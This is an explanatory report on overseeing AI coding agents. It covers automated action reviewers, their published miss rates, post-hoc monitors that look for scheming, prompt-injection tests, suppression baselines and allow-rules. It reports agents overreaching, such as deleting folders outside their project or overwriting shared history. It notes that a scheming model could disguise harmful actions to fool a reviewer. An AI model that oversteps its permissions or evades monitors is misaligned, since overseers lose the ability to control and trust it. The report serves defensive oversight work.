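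*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. They call the snapshot illustrative and say the proportions depend on how a team sets up its sandbox.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox after the automated reviewer approved | 713 |
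| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Three actions interrupted someone, compared with the 720 that would have done so without the automated reviewer. The sandbox also prevents many interruptions, because it limits what 93% of the actions can do without a model having to judge them. If too many routine requests still need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder that the agent often needs.

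If two of these 10,000 actions were dangerous, as in the worked example, and the automated reviewer denied 1.8 of them on average, about a quarter of its seven denials would be correct. For the monitor with a 5% false-positive rate, only one in 280 flags would be. This assumes that both dangerous actions try to leave the sandbox, because an action inside it, such as deleting the wrong file in a permitted folder, never triggers a review.

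### What the published error rates measure

The two companies have tested their reviewers on very different material, so the miss rates below don't show which product is safer.

| Published by | Tested on | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
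| Anthropic, August | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

Anthropic describes the 17% as "the honest number" because it comes from agents that went too far while trying to help. With only 52 cases, though, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases were actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. A model may find those harder to recognise too.

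In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

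The 11% comes from the tester study, whose commands were clearly dangerous, so the reviewer might do worse on disguised ones. Apollo deliberately made its attacks hard to detect. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's project and how to handle data. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in that final test, so the improvement is less likely to be limited to familiar examples.

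OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers prompt injections that try to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues include attacks that delete or tamper with data, the rate rises to 9.8%. They say most of the extra misses weren't serious, and that researchers often agreed with the automated reviewer's decision to allow those actions.

An automated reviewer's contribution can be hard to separate from the agent's own resistance to attacks. In another test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with all checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. That is a much clearer sign that an automated reviewer helps, although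 OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the result.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

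*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found that an early version of auto mode missed far more when tasks deliberately left the limits of the agent's permission unclear. This was partly because agents could do the same damage through file edits that auto mode didn't review.

False positives matter less with an automated reviewer than with a human one. In the worked example, blocking 0.4% of harmless actions would mean about 40 wrong blocks a day and fewer than two correct ones. About 96% of blocks would be wrong, far above Google's 10% ceiling on useless findings. But a wrong block usually just makes the agent retry, and it doesn't teach a person to ignore warnings. An automated reviewer can therefore be much more cautious than a monitor that sends every flag to a person.

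### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to the testers and to auto mode, so its counts also show how often both made the same mistake.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Including those that only a tester caught raises the total to 89.6%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. The commands that auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

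Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used to arrive at the 5% figure. If a few of them account for most of the 116 misses, the figure mainly describes those commands.

Having people like these testers approve every command as a second check would be a poor use of time, because they would have to answer all the usual prompts to stop six more dangerous commands in 1,053. But the study didn't test developers on their own projects. Those developers may know that a database is the only copy or that a colleague is still using a server, and could catch mistakes that neither the testers nor a model would recognise.

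The study also didn't test people who see only the few actions an automated reviewer sends them. They should do better, because they would see fewer prompts and a larger share of them would be dangerous, but they could still make the process worse if they can overturn blocks. If people had the final say on all 937 blocked commands and approved them as readily as the testers did, only 137 blocks would stand, and the process would stop 13% of the dangerous commands instead of 89%.

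People would probably be more careful if warned that a reviewer had already blocked the command. Even so, overturning a block should take more than one click. Codex allows a single retry with a second review, which is a good model. Auto mode is stricter about leaks of code or secrets, which its reviewer is designed never to approve. A user who wants to send such data has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

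### Monitoring after the action

OpenAI also runs a monitor that examines its internal coding agents' work afterwards. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own plan.

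A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one properly. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke or imitate misbehaviour. Like planted tests, these alerts give reviewers regular practice on known cases. They also make the total number of alerts a poor measure of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as some they hadn't. This is encouraging, but it compares the monitor only with what employees noticed, so it can't show how much both missed. IT Brief Australia notes that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run.

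Such a monitor can work with other security tools. At OpenAI, security software reports when Codex does something unusual on an employee's computer (*Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, 2026). A model then reads the user's original request, the agent's actions and the approval decisions, and gives the security team its analysis. The team judges whether the agent behaved as expected, made an honest mistake or did something that needs a full investigation.

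### Check a sample of approved actions

People who review only denials can learn how often the automated reviewer blocks harmless actions, but not how often it approves dangerous ones. In OpenAI's snapshot, someone could study all seven denials and still not know whether any of the 713 approved actions were dangerous.

This also makes the feedback one-sided. A developer who is wrongly blocked has reason to complain or add an exception, but nobody complains about a wrong approval until someone discovers the damage. If a team adjusts the reviewer only in response to complaints, nearly every change will make it more permissive.

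Claude Code's built-in review screen has this limitation. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a tab of recently denied actions, which shows the agent's own description of a shell command instead of the command itself. To check approvals, a team has to read the full session records. OpenAI's Codex stores review transcripts on the user's computer by default, and companies can export the approval decisions to their own logs.

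A purely random sample finds very little when mistakes are rare. Suppose that the 713 daily approvals include a dangerous one every five days. Someone who read 50 random approvals a day would come across one about every 70 days, if they recognised it. It is more productive to take extra samples where mistakes are likely:

- irreversible actions, and actions that affect shared systems
- actions that the agent took soon after a denial, such as the four "safer" alternatives in OpenAI's snapshot
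- actions that were acceptable only because the user had supposedly agreed to them, since this judgement caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined

A team that builds its own two-stage reviewer can find missed actions even more efficiently by sampling those that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage missed 6.6% of the real cases of overreach, and both stages together missed 17%, so the first stage had flagged about 60% of the missed actions before the second cleared them. Only about 8% of harmless actions followed the same path. A sample from this group would contain roughly seven times as many dangerous actions as a random sample of the same size, although the estimate again depends on just 52 cases.

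The remaining approvals are still worth sampling, because otherwise the team would learn only about the mistakes it expects. Suppose 60 of the 713 daily approvals failed the first stage, and someone reads 20 of those and 20 of the others each day. After 30 days, they have read 600 from each group and found three dangerous actions in the first group and none in the second. The table shows what these invented results would mean.

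| | Approvals in 30 days | Read | Dangerous ones found | Dangerous ones in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the second stage | 1,800 | 600 | 3 | about 9 |
| Passed the first stage | 19,590 | 600 | 0 | up to about 98 |

The last figure is the upper limit at 95% confidence, so finding nothing in 600 approvals doesn't show that the group is safe. Sampling is more useful for finding the kinds of mistakes the reviewer makes, which the team can turn into tests.

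The automated reviewer is much easier to test than people are. In the tester study, the reviewer's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. A team can run hundreds of its own dangerous and harmless commands through the reviewer at once, without tiring anyone or waiting months for results. The team should repeat the tests whenever the model behind the reviewer changes. Claude Code's automated reviewer, for example, has moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 since Anthropic published the reviewer's first error rates.

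Almost everything in the sample is harmless, which is the usual problem for the person reading it. Mixing in actions the automated reviewer denied would make dangerous actions less rare, and hiding its decisions would stop them from influencing the person. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. Planting tests among the approvals would show whether the person is still reading carefully.

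### Whether people should still approve actions

The companies want to replace permission prompts partly because the prompts drive people to turn off protection. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues say Codex users switch to full access because the prompts frustrate them and prevent them from leaving long tasks running. For these users, the alternative to an automated reviewer is almost no protection.

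Reports about Codex suggest that the risk is real. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or Auto-review. Sottiaux didn't say how many people work that way, so we can't tell from the reports how much these protections reduce the risk.

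Anthropic acknowledged in March 2026 that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who do read each prompt carefully. After making auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and shouldn't serve as protection against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

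A team that uses an automated reviewer has to decide in advance which actions a person must approve, because any action the reviewer wrongly allows will run without a person's approval. Anthropic explains how to make Claude Code always prompt the user before chosen commands, such as those that publish code, while auto mode handles the rest. A user can also tell the agent not to publish anything yet, and the reviewer will enforce that. But the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so a stored rule is safer.

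A more fundamental objection is that only people know what they want. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that human judgement of intent remains indispensable for five reasons:

- Users' requests are too imprecise to serve as the standard for judging an action.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a perfect model couldn't supply it.
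- An attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model that checks it.
- A direct rule, such as one that limits the agent to a single folder, is more reliable than a guess about what the user wants.
- Companies that build agents have kept people involved. All 21 products in the survey relied on some form of human approval, limits or rules.

The fifth reason is Wang and colleagues' conclusion that no product trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe. This still holds for products as a whole, but no longer for each action. Auto mode and Auto-review, both available by the end of April 2026, let a model make the final decision on many individual actions, while people set the limits around those decisions and deal with repeated denials.

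The argument about missing information is much stronger, and Anthropic's results support it, since most of the misses it examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to. Better models won't remove this problem if the user never stated the limit. But the tester study shows that a prompt for every command is a poor way to get that information. Wang and colleagues also accept that current approval prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". They suggest that a model should look for ambiguities and ask about them before the task begins, while the user is already thinking about what the agent should do. The user could then say which branches the agent may delete, and the automated reviewer could enforce that limit.

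Mitchell and colleagues raise a different concern, that overseers lose their skills unless organisations actively support them. They draw on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the times when they must step in. In OpenAI's snapshot, a person would decide on only three of 10,000 actions, the ones that the agent and the automated reviewer couldn't resolve between them. Someone who no longer follows the work may have trouble judging them.

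Much of the evidence for this comes from other uses of automation and AI, including a study of essay writing, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. It doesn't show how quickly people who review agents lose their skills, or whether answering hundreds of routine prompts would preserve those skills, which the testers' low catch rate makes doubtful.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that don't require those prompts. They recommend that people re-examine past decisions, be tested with planted errors, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. A weekly review of sampled approvals would provide some of this practice. The researchers also advise against giving oversight to someone who benefits when the agent's action goes ahead, so someone other than the developer who was waiting for the result should review the sample.

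## Show only new findings

A reviewer's queue can also fill up with findings that someone has already seen, and a baseline can hide these. The best-known evidence for hiding them comes from Facebook, where developers fixed almost none of the findings from a nightly scan but over 70% of those that appeared as comments on their latest code changes. Hiding old findings probably explains only part of that difference. A baseline also relies on software to decide which findings are old, and a wrong decision can hide a real danger.

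### Infer's two deployments at Facebook

Infer is a static analyser that looks for faults such as crashes and memory errors in Facebook's mobile apps and server code. At first, Facebook ran it every night on the whole codebase of its Android app. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 findings to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers acted on almost none. The team believed it had cut false findings to less than 20% of the total, so most of the assigned findings were probably correct.

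Facebook then ran Infer on each code change when a developer submitted it for review. Facebook aimed for an average run time of 15 to 20 minutes, and Infer posted its findings as comments beside the code. By default, it reported only problems that the change had introduced. The analysis and its share of false findings were the same as before, but developers now fixed over 70% of what it reported.

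The first group was small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If developers had fixed 2 of 25 assigned findings, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 26%. It's harder to tell what caused the improvement, because at least three things changed at once. Developers got the findings while they were still working on the code, so they didn't have to drop another task. The findings also went to the person whose change had caused them, whereas a fault from the nightly scan might have been introduced by someone who had since left the company. And the faults were new, in code not yet in use.

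Facebook's developers credited the timing and the relevance. Sadowski and colleagues describe a survey at Google that gives better evidence that newness matters. Google asked some developers about problems the compiler had just reported, and others about the same kinds of problems in code already in the codebase. Respondents considered 74% of the compiler's reports to be real problems, but only 21% of those in existing code. The researchers attribute the difference to tests and reviews, which have probably caught the worst faults by the time code joins the codebase. But a developer whose program won't build may also be quicker to call the problem real.

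Old findings can still matter to people whose job is to look for them, such as the security engineers who search Zoncolan's full list. Facebook also runs Infer on whole codebases for periodic clean-ups. A team could measure the effect of newness by taking a random half of its code changes and also showing developers the old findings in the files they are already editing. If developers fixed both kinds equally often, there would be little reason to hide the old ones.

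### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Google's experience suggests that showing only new findings isn't enough. Between 2006 and 2011, it tried three ways of getting developers to use FindBugs, a Java analyser, and all three failed.

In 2006, Google began running FindBugs on its entire codebase every night and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. The dashboard was outside their usual work, and separating new findings from old ones distracted them.

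A small team then reviewed the new findings from each nightly run by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. Developers no longer had to sort old findings from new, but the team couldn't keep up this work at Google's scale. A company-wide clean-up week in 2009 also showed that many findings were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

In its third attempt, Google posted FindBugs results as comments during code review. As with Facebook's later success with Infer, the findings reached the right person at the right time and were supposed to be new, but the software sometimes mistook old findings for new ones. Sadowski and colleagues don't say how often this happened. They give two other reasons why Google dropped the comments when it replaced its review tool in 2011: developers had lost confidence because of useless findings, and individual filters meant that colleagues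 saw different results. Tricorder, the successor, has the 10% ceiling on useless findings.

Both later attempts focused on new findings, so a team that hides old findings but still shows many false alarms among the new ones could repeat Google's third failure.

### How a tool decides what is new

The usual method for recognising old findings has four steps. The standards organisation OASIS describes it in SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format), its standard file format for analysers' findings.

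1. Run the analyser and store all its findings as the baseline.
2. Compute a fingerprint for each finding from details that should stay the same, such as the name of the analyser, the rule that the code broke and the path of the file.
3. Run the analyser again later, and compute fingerprints for the current findings in the same way.
4. Compare the two sets and label each finding.

If $B$ is the set of fingerprints in the baseline and $C$ the set from the current run, then

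$$\text{new} = C \setminus B, \qquad \text{absent} = B \setminus C, \qquad \text{in both} = B \cap C$$

SARIF divides the findings in both sets into "unchanged" and "updated". An updated finding has changed in a way that the tool treats as significant, so the tool has to compare more than the fingerprints. A team might show its developers the new and updated findings, close the absent ones and hide the rest. Infer makes a simpler comparison. According to its manual, the `reportdiff` command sorts findings into introduced, fixed and preexisting, with no category for changed ones.

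OASIS advises against putting line numbers in a fingerprint. If a developer adds a few lines at the top of a file, every finding below them moves down, and the tool would report them all as new. Facebook's Infer instead computes a hash (a short code derived from longer data) from the bug type and the parts of the error message that don't depend on location. Facebook wanted to avoid showing developers problems they would regard as old, even after someone had moved a file or rearranged its contents.

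Leaving out the line number can make it harder to tell similar findings apart. For example, if a tool searches documentation for words that a company doesn't want to use, two different words in the same file would break the same rule. OASIS therefore lets the tool add the word itself to the fingerprint, an addition called a partial fingerprint. In *partialFingerprints* (2018), an OASIS mailing-list discussion about the standard, Michael Fanning described matching as a complex algorithm that may fall back on partial fingerprints when it can't find an exact match.

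### Five findings on two days

Suppose an analyser finds five problems in a small web shop on Monday, and the team stores them as its baseline. By Tuesday, developers have made several changes. The table compares three ways of matching findings to the baseline. The simplest compares each finding's rule, file path and line number. A better one replaces the line number with the name of the function, the block of code that contains the problem. The third also uses a list of renamed files and checks where the data in each finding comes from.

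| Monday's finding | Change by Tuesday | Label using line number | Label using function name | Label using function name, renamed files and data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` in `billing.py` may use an empty value | Three lines added above it | new | unchanged | unchanged |
| `save` in `export.py` leaves a file open | File renamed `backup.py` | new | new | unchanged |
| `run_report` in `admin.py` puts unchecked text into a system command | Text now comes from a public web form | unchanged | unchanged | updated |
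| `send` in `mail.py` contains a password | Password removed | absent | absent | absent |
| `find` in `users.py` ignores an error | None | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The finding in `admin.py` is the one that matters. On Monday, the text came from a settings file that only staff could edit, so the risk was small. On Tuesday, a change in another file let anyone who filled in the web form try to run commands on the shop's server, although `admin.py` itself looked the same. Both simpler methods hide this finding and show the developers at least one old problem instead.

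Wherever the table shows an old finding as new, the tool also labels Monday's record of it absent. After the renaming, it would count one open file as fixed and another as introduced, so the team's figures would include a fix that never happened. Infer's `reportdiff` accepts a list of renamed files to prevent this, and has an option to skip some duplicates that appear as both fixed and introduced.

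The third method works only if the analyser can trace where data comes from. Zoncolan does this by following untrusted text through Facebook's code until it reaches a sensitive operation. An analyser that only checks each line for a risky command would report the same thing on both days, so no fingerprint could reveal the difference.

### Two kinds of matching error

When a tool mistakes an old finding for a new one, someone wastes time on it. OASIS accepts some of these errors because a perfectly stable fingerprint is hard to design and a team can cope with a few false "new" labels. But those few may be a large share of what developers see when old findings far outnumber new ones, which is the same base-rate problem that harmless actions cause. Suppose a project has 5,000 old findings and gains 10 new ones a day. If edits break the match for 1% of the old findings each day, 50 of them reappear,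 and only 10 of the 60 findings labelled new really are. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, a third of the findings labelled new would be old.

The opposite mistake, treating a new finding as old, is worse because nobody sees it. Suppose a developer adds a second unchecked command to `run_report`. It breaks the same rule in the same function of the same file, so a fingerprint made from those three details would match Monday's record. The tool could count how many findings share a fingerprint and report when the count rises. But if the developer fixed the first command while adding the second, the count would stay at one.

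Adding more detail to the fingerprint makes this mistake less likely, but old findings reappear more often after harmless edits. For a style rule, a team can reasonably prefer a loose match. For dangers such as unchecked commands, it should use a strict match and accept more repeats. A repeat takes a reviewer perhaps thirty seconds, while a wrongly hidden finding lowers the share of dangerous flags that reviewers see.

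The two errors also need different tests. Developers will complain about repeats, but a team has to look for findings the tool has wrongly hidden. The team can add a known fault next to an old one in a test copy of the code and check whether the tool reports it. The team should also rename files and move functions in that copy to see how many old findings come back.

### A baseline can hide findings that nobody has read

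The choice of baseline also affects which findings reviewers see. OASIS describes a project that compares each night's results with the previous night's. A problem introduced on Thursday is marked new that night, but by Friday night it is in the baseline and is marked unchanged. OASIS raises this because it can trigger unnecessary steps in an automated build. The consequence is more serious for reviewers, because anyone who misses Thursday's report may never see the problem. A team can avoid this by comparing against a fixed baseline or by keeping each new finding on the list until someone has decided what to do about it.

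An old finding should therefore have a different status from one that someone has chosen to ignore. SARIF stores such decisions separately, as suppressions, which can be accepted, under review or rejected and can include a written reason. But tools can blur the distinction. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026), the manual for a commercial analyser, recommends the same feature for old warnings that a team plans to revisit and for false positives that it wants to hide. Unless the team records which are which, nobody can later tell the warnings that a person judged harmless from those that nobody examined.

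When a finding is absent because the problem is gone, the team should delete its baseline entry. In the web shop, a developer removed the password from `mail.py`. If its entry stays in a fixed baseline and someone puts the password back a month later, the tool will treat it as an old finding and hide it. Before deleting entries, the team should check that the analyser finished its run. An analyser that crashes halfway could make thousands of findings look absent, and if their entries were deleted, they would all return as new the next night. SARIF files can record a failed run or a serious error, so a tool can check for this automatically.

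### What an upgrade does to the baseline

An analyser upgrade can make old findings look new even if the code hasn't changed. One cause is a change in how the tool computes fingerprints. OASIS's solution is to store several versions of each fingerprint. If the baseline contains versions 1 and 2 and the upgraded tool produces versions 2 and 3, the comparison should use version 2. If the two runs had no version in common, the whole backlog could show up as new.

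Renamed rules cause similar trouble. The developers of Pylint, a Python analyser, renamed its "broad-except" check "broad-exception-caught". *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 99 comments in ten projects that still used the old name to hide the warning, none of which hid anything any more. Upgrades can also disrupt suppressions in ways that are harder to explain. In a forum post, *@SuppressWarnings being ignored*, a user of the analyser SonarQube reported a large spike in findings that the team had already suppressed, and suspected that the move to version 10.4 had caused it.

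An improved analyser may also find real faults in old code that its predecessor missed. These are new by SARIF's definition because they weren't in the baseline, but the developer who submits the next change didn't cause them. The team can run the upgraded analyser on the code before and after each change, so that any difference comes from the change itself. Infer's process allows for this, since it also analyses the version the change started from. However, this method would hide every old fault that the upgrade was supposed to reveal, so someone should review those separately when the upgrade arrives, starting with the most severe.

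A monitor that uses a language model may also describe the same action differently each time. OASIS warns that fingerprints are less useful when they include details that vary between runs. A fingerprint for an agent's action should therefore come from the action itself, not from the monitor's explanation of it.

### Unchanged code can become dangerous

Some tools use a shortcut and show only findings on the lines that a developer has changed. Sadowski and colleagues give an example of a bug that this would miss. A Java program computes a hash from several values, and one line combines a value `f` with a copy of itself shifted by 32 binary digits:

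`result = 31 * result + (int) (f ^ (f >>> 32));`

This works when `f` is a 64-bit number, because the shift brings the upper half down to be combined with the lower half. Suppose a developer later changes `f` to a 32-bit number in another part of the file. Java then treats a shift of 32 as no shift, so the program combines `f` with itself. The `^` operation gives 0 for any two identical values, so `f` no longer affects the result. The program still compiles, and the faulty line is unchanged. Google found and fixed 31 cases of this bug in its codebase when it introduced a check for it.

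A tool that compares all findings before and after the change would report this bug as new, while one that looks only at changed lines would hide it. But comparing findings doesn't help with cases like `run_report`, where the analyser had already reported the problem and only its consequences changed. To catch those, the team has to record why it considered a finding harmless. If the reason was "only staff can edit this text", the tool should show the finding again when the source of the text changes.

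### Suppressed warnings can hide later ones

Hu and colleagues studied what happens to suppressed warnings as code changes. In Python, a suppression is usually a comment that tells the analyser not to report a certain kind of warning on a line, in a block of code or in a whole file. The researchers counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular open-source projects, or about one for every 900 lines of code. The number in a project generally grew over time, and some had been there for more than eight years.

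In the ten projects examined closely, 952 of the 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) hid no warnings. Often a developer had fixed the problem and forgotten to remove the comment that suppressed the warning. These leftover comments clutter the code and can later hide new warnings. In one case, a developer changed the class (a template for objects) on which the surrounding code was based. A line that had not been edited then caused a warning, which was hidden by an old comment that had previously had no effect.

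The researchers then searched 1,537 suppression histories for cases where a suppression came to hide more warnings over time. They found 59, which together hid at least 184 additional warnings. Six of them had hidden nothing at some earlier point. In one example, a comment near the top of a test file first hid three warnings and later hid 56 more. The later warnings all concerned a different part of the program, and the nearest was 264 lines below the comment. In 36 of the 59 cases, one developer edited the file when the suppression first appeared and another edited it when the suppression began to hide more, so the second developer may not have known it existed.

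Suppressions that covered a whole file caused 34 of the 59 cases, though they made up only about 6% of the suppressions in the ten projects. Suppressions for a single line made up 55% and accounted for only four cases. The counts of suppressions and cases don't cover exactly the same periods, but the difference is large. A baseline can have the same weakness if its fingerprints are too loose. A fingerprint that contains only the rule and the file path works much like a suppression for the whole file, and will hide any later violation of that rule in the file.

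Hu and colleagues didn't show that the hidden warnings caused damage. They call these suppressions "potentially unintended" because a developer may have known about the comment and accepted its effect. Many of the suppressions they counted concerned naming and style, and only 0.5% of those in the 46 projects were for security warnings. However, their method counts warnings instead of tracking each one, so it misses cases where a new warning replaced an old one.

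A suppressed warning may still be correct. When the researchers examined why people suppressed warnings or left them unfixed, false positives accounted for 34% of cases. In another 27%, developers agreed with the warning but decided not to act on it, for example because the code was unfinished or the fix would take too much work. More than half of these cases came from student projects, so the proportions may differ in professional code. Decisions like these can go out of date, and Hu and colleagues suggest that tools show suppressed warnings again after some time.

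Tools are beginning to help clean up suppressions. Pylint can report suppressions that no longer hide anything, although this option is off by default. *RFR* (Joelsson, 2025), a message on a mailing list for Java's developers, quotes a proposal by Archie Cobbs to add a similar warning to the Java compiler. In July 2025, Microsoft announced better tracking of suppressions in its C++ analyser, including the reasons for them. In coding agents, a close equivalent of a suppression is a stored permission, which lets an agent repeat a kind of action without asking again.

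## Decide which agent actions may repeat without a new flag

Stored permissions, or allow-rules, work like a baseline but hide much more. A baseline hides individual code findings, which anyone can examine later and which stay the same until someone changes the code. An allow-rule exempts every later action that fits its pattern, including actions nobody had thought of when the rule was approved, and each action takes effect as soon as it runs.

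Users can easily approve more than they intend. In an example from Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, the agent asks to run `npm test`, which starts a project's tests, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so a user who chooses this answer after reading one command also approves every other command that matches the pattern, in all later sessions in the same code repository.

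### Four definitions of "the same action"

The strictest definition of a repeated action is the exact same command. It saves the fewest prompts, because a new file name or option makes a different command. It also misses changes in the files that a command uses. If an agent edits `setup.py` between two runs of `python3 setup.py`, the same approved command runs different code.

A looser definition compares only the beginning of the command. This can save many prompts because agents use a few programs repeatedly. *FACET* (2026) counted 39,136 shell commands in successful agent runs and found that three program names accounted for 69.5% of them and ten for 88.4%. Many of these commands only read files, which Claude Code usually allows without asking. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted only commands that change something, and 21.2% of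 those ran Python scripts. Two rules, for `python` and `python3`, would remove the prompts for about a fifth of them. Both samples come from research on training agents, so the shares may differ in everyday development.

But a program's name is a poor guide to what a command does. `cat` can display a file or create one, and `python3` can do almost anything. A longer prefix is safer. `git log *` covers only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` also covers the destructive `git reset --hard`.

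A third definition combines a tool with a target, such as edits in one folder or requests to one website. It reduces prompts while the agent keeps working in the same place, but misses changes in what the agent writes or sends there. A rule that names only the tool is much weaker. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replayed 50 real agent sessions with 1,435 tool calls and identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had already approved, though many of these may have been harmless. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another project. An "Always Allow" rule for each tool would have caught none of the 291. Claude Code's auto mode blocked only six, because its automated reviewer checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether it exceeds an earlier approval.

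The fourth definition is the action's effect. Li and colleagues' own system, ConLeash, classifies each call by what it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what it changes. Calls within the limits that the user has approved run without a prompt. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls, although the researchers had used the same kind of limits to decide which calls to count. In a trial with 16 people, it let 41.9% of calls run without a prompt.

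This definition misses changes that the software misclassifies. When Yan tested a language model that sorts tools by their consequences, a rule forbidding one category would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it. A sandbox avoids this problem because it restricts what a command can do, however the agent writes it. Since 93% of the actions in Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot stayed inside a sandbox, a team can use one for most work and keep allow-rules for the few routine actions that must leave it.

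### A more detailed rule isn't always a better one

Phone designers faced the same question earlier, because an app may ask for a user's location or messages thousands of times. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) followed 131 Android users for about six weeks and asked whether they would have allowed requests that their apps had just made. The researchers then calculated how often a person's first answer matched their later ones under different definitions of "the same request". The last column covers the 47% of participants whose answers depended on the situation.

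| What has to match | Prompts per person | Median match, everyone | Median match, situation-dependent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of permission | 3.8 | 82% | 58% |
| App | 9.1 | 83% | 64% |
| App and permission | 12.3 | 85% | 64% |
| Permission, app on screen, and whether the requesting app was visible | 16.9 | 85% | 67% |

The last row has more than four times as many prompts as the first, but its match is only nine percentage points better, even for the people whose answers varied. The other participants allowed or denied nearly everything, so almost any definition worked for them. These answers were about privacy preferences, not dangerous actions, but they suggest that a rule should include only details that would change the user's answer. For an upload, the destination probably matters more than the exact file name.

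Whether an action may repeat without a new flag can also depend on the circumstances. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), 36 phone users wanted to block 29% of the requests from apps they could see running and 43% of those from apps they couldn't. A developer might similarly approve a command while watching the agent but not want the same command to run unattended overnight.

### Many users allow almost everything

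Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python and Node, which run whatever code they receive. Anthropic considers the interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users had a very broad rule. Even at 24%, many people who appear to approve commands individually never see the most powerful commands.

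Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes both people who silenced only `npm test` and people who turned off every check, so it shows that most users want fewer prompts, but not how many work without any checks.

OpenAI found a similar pattern among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file permanently allowed starting another Codex agent with its safeguards off.

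Some users write broad rules just to get rid of prompts. In Li and colleagues' trial, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" for this reason. Others try narrow rules first. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's account of using Claude Code, describes a week spent on more than 80 patterns. Commands that chained several steps still triggered prompts, and the developer eventually switched to a broad rule. Claude Code now checks each step of a chained command separately and can save up to five rules from one approval, which should make narrow rules less frustrating.

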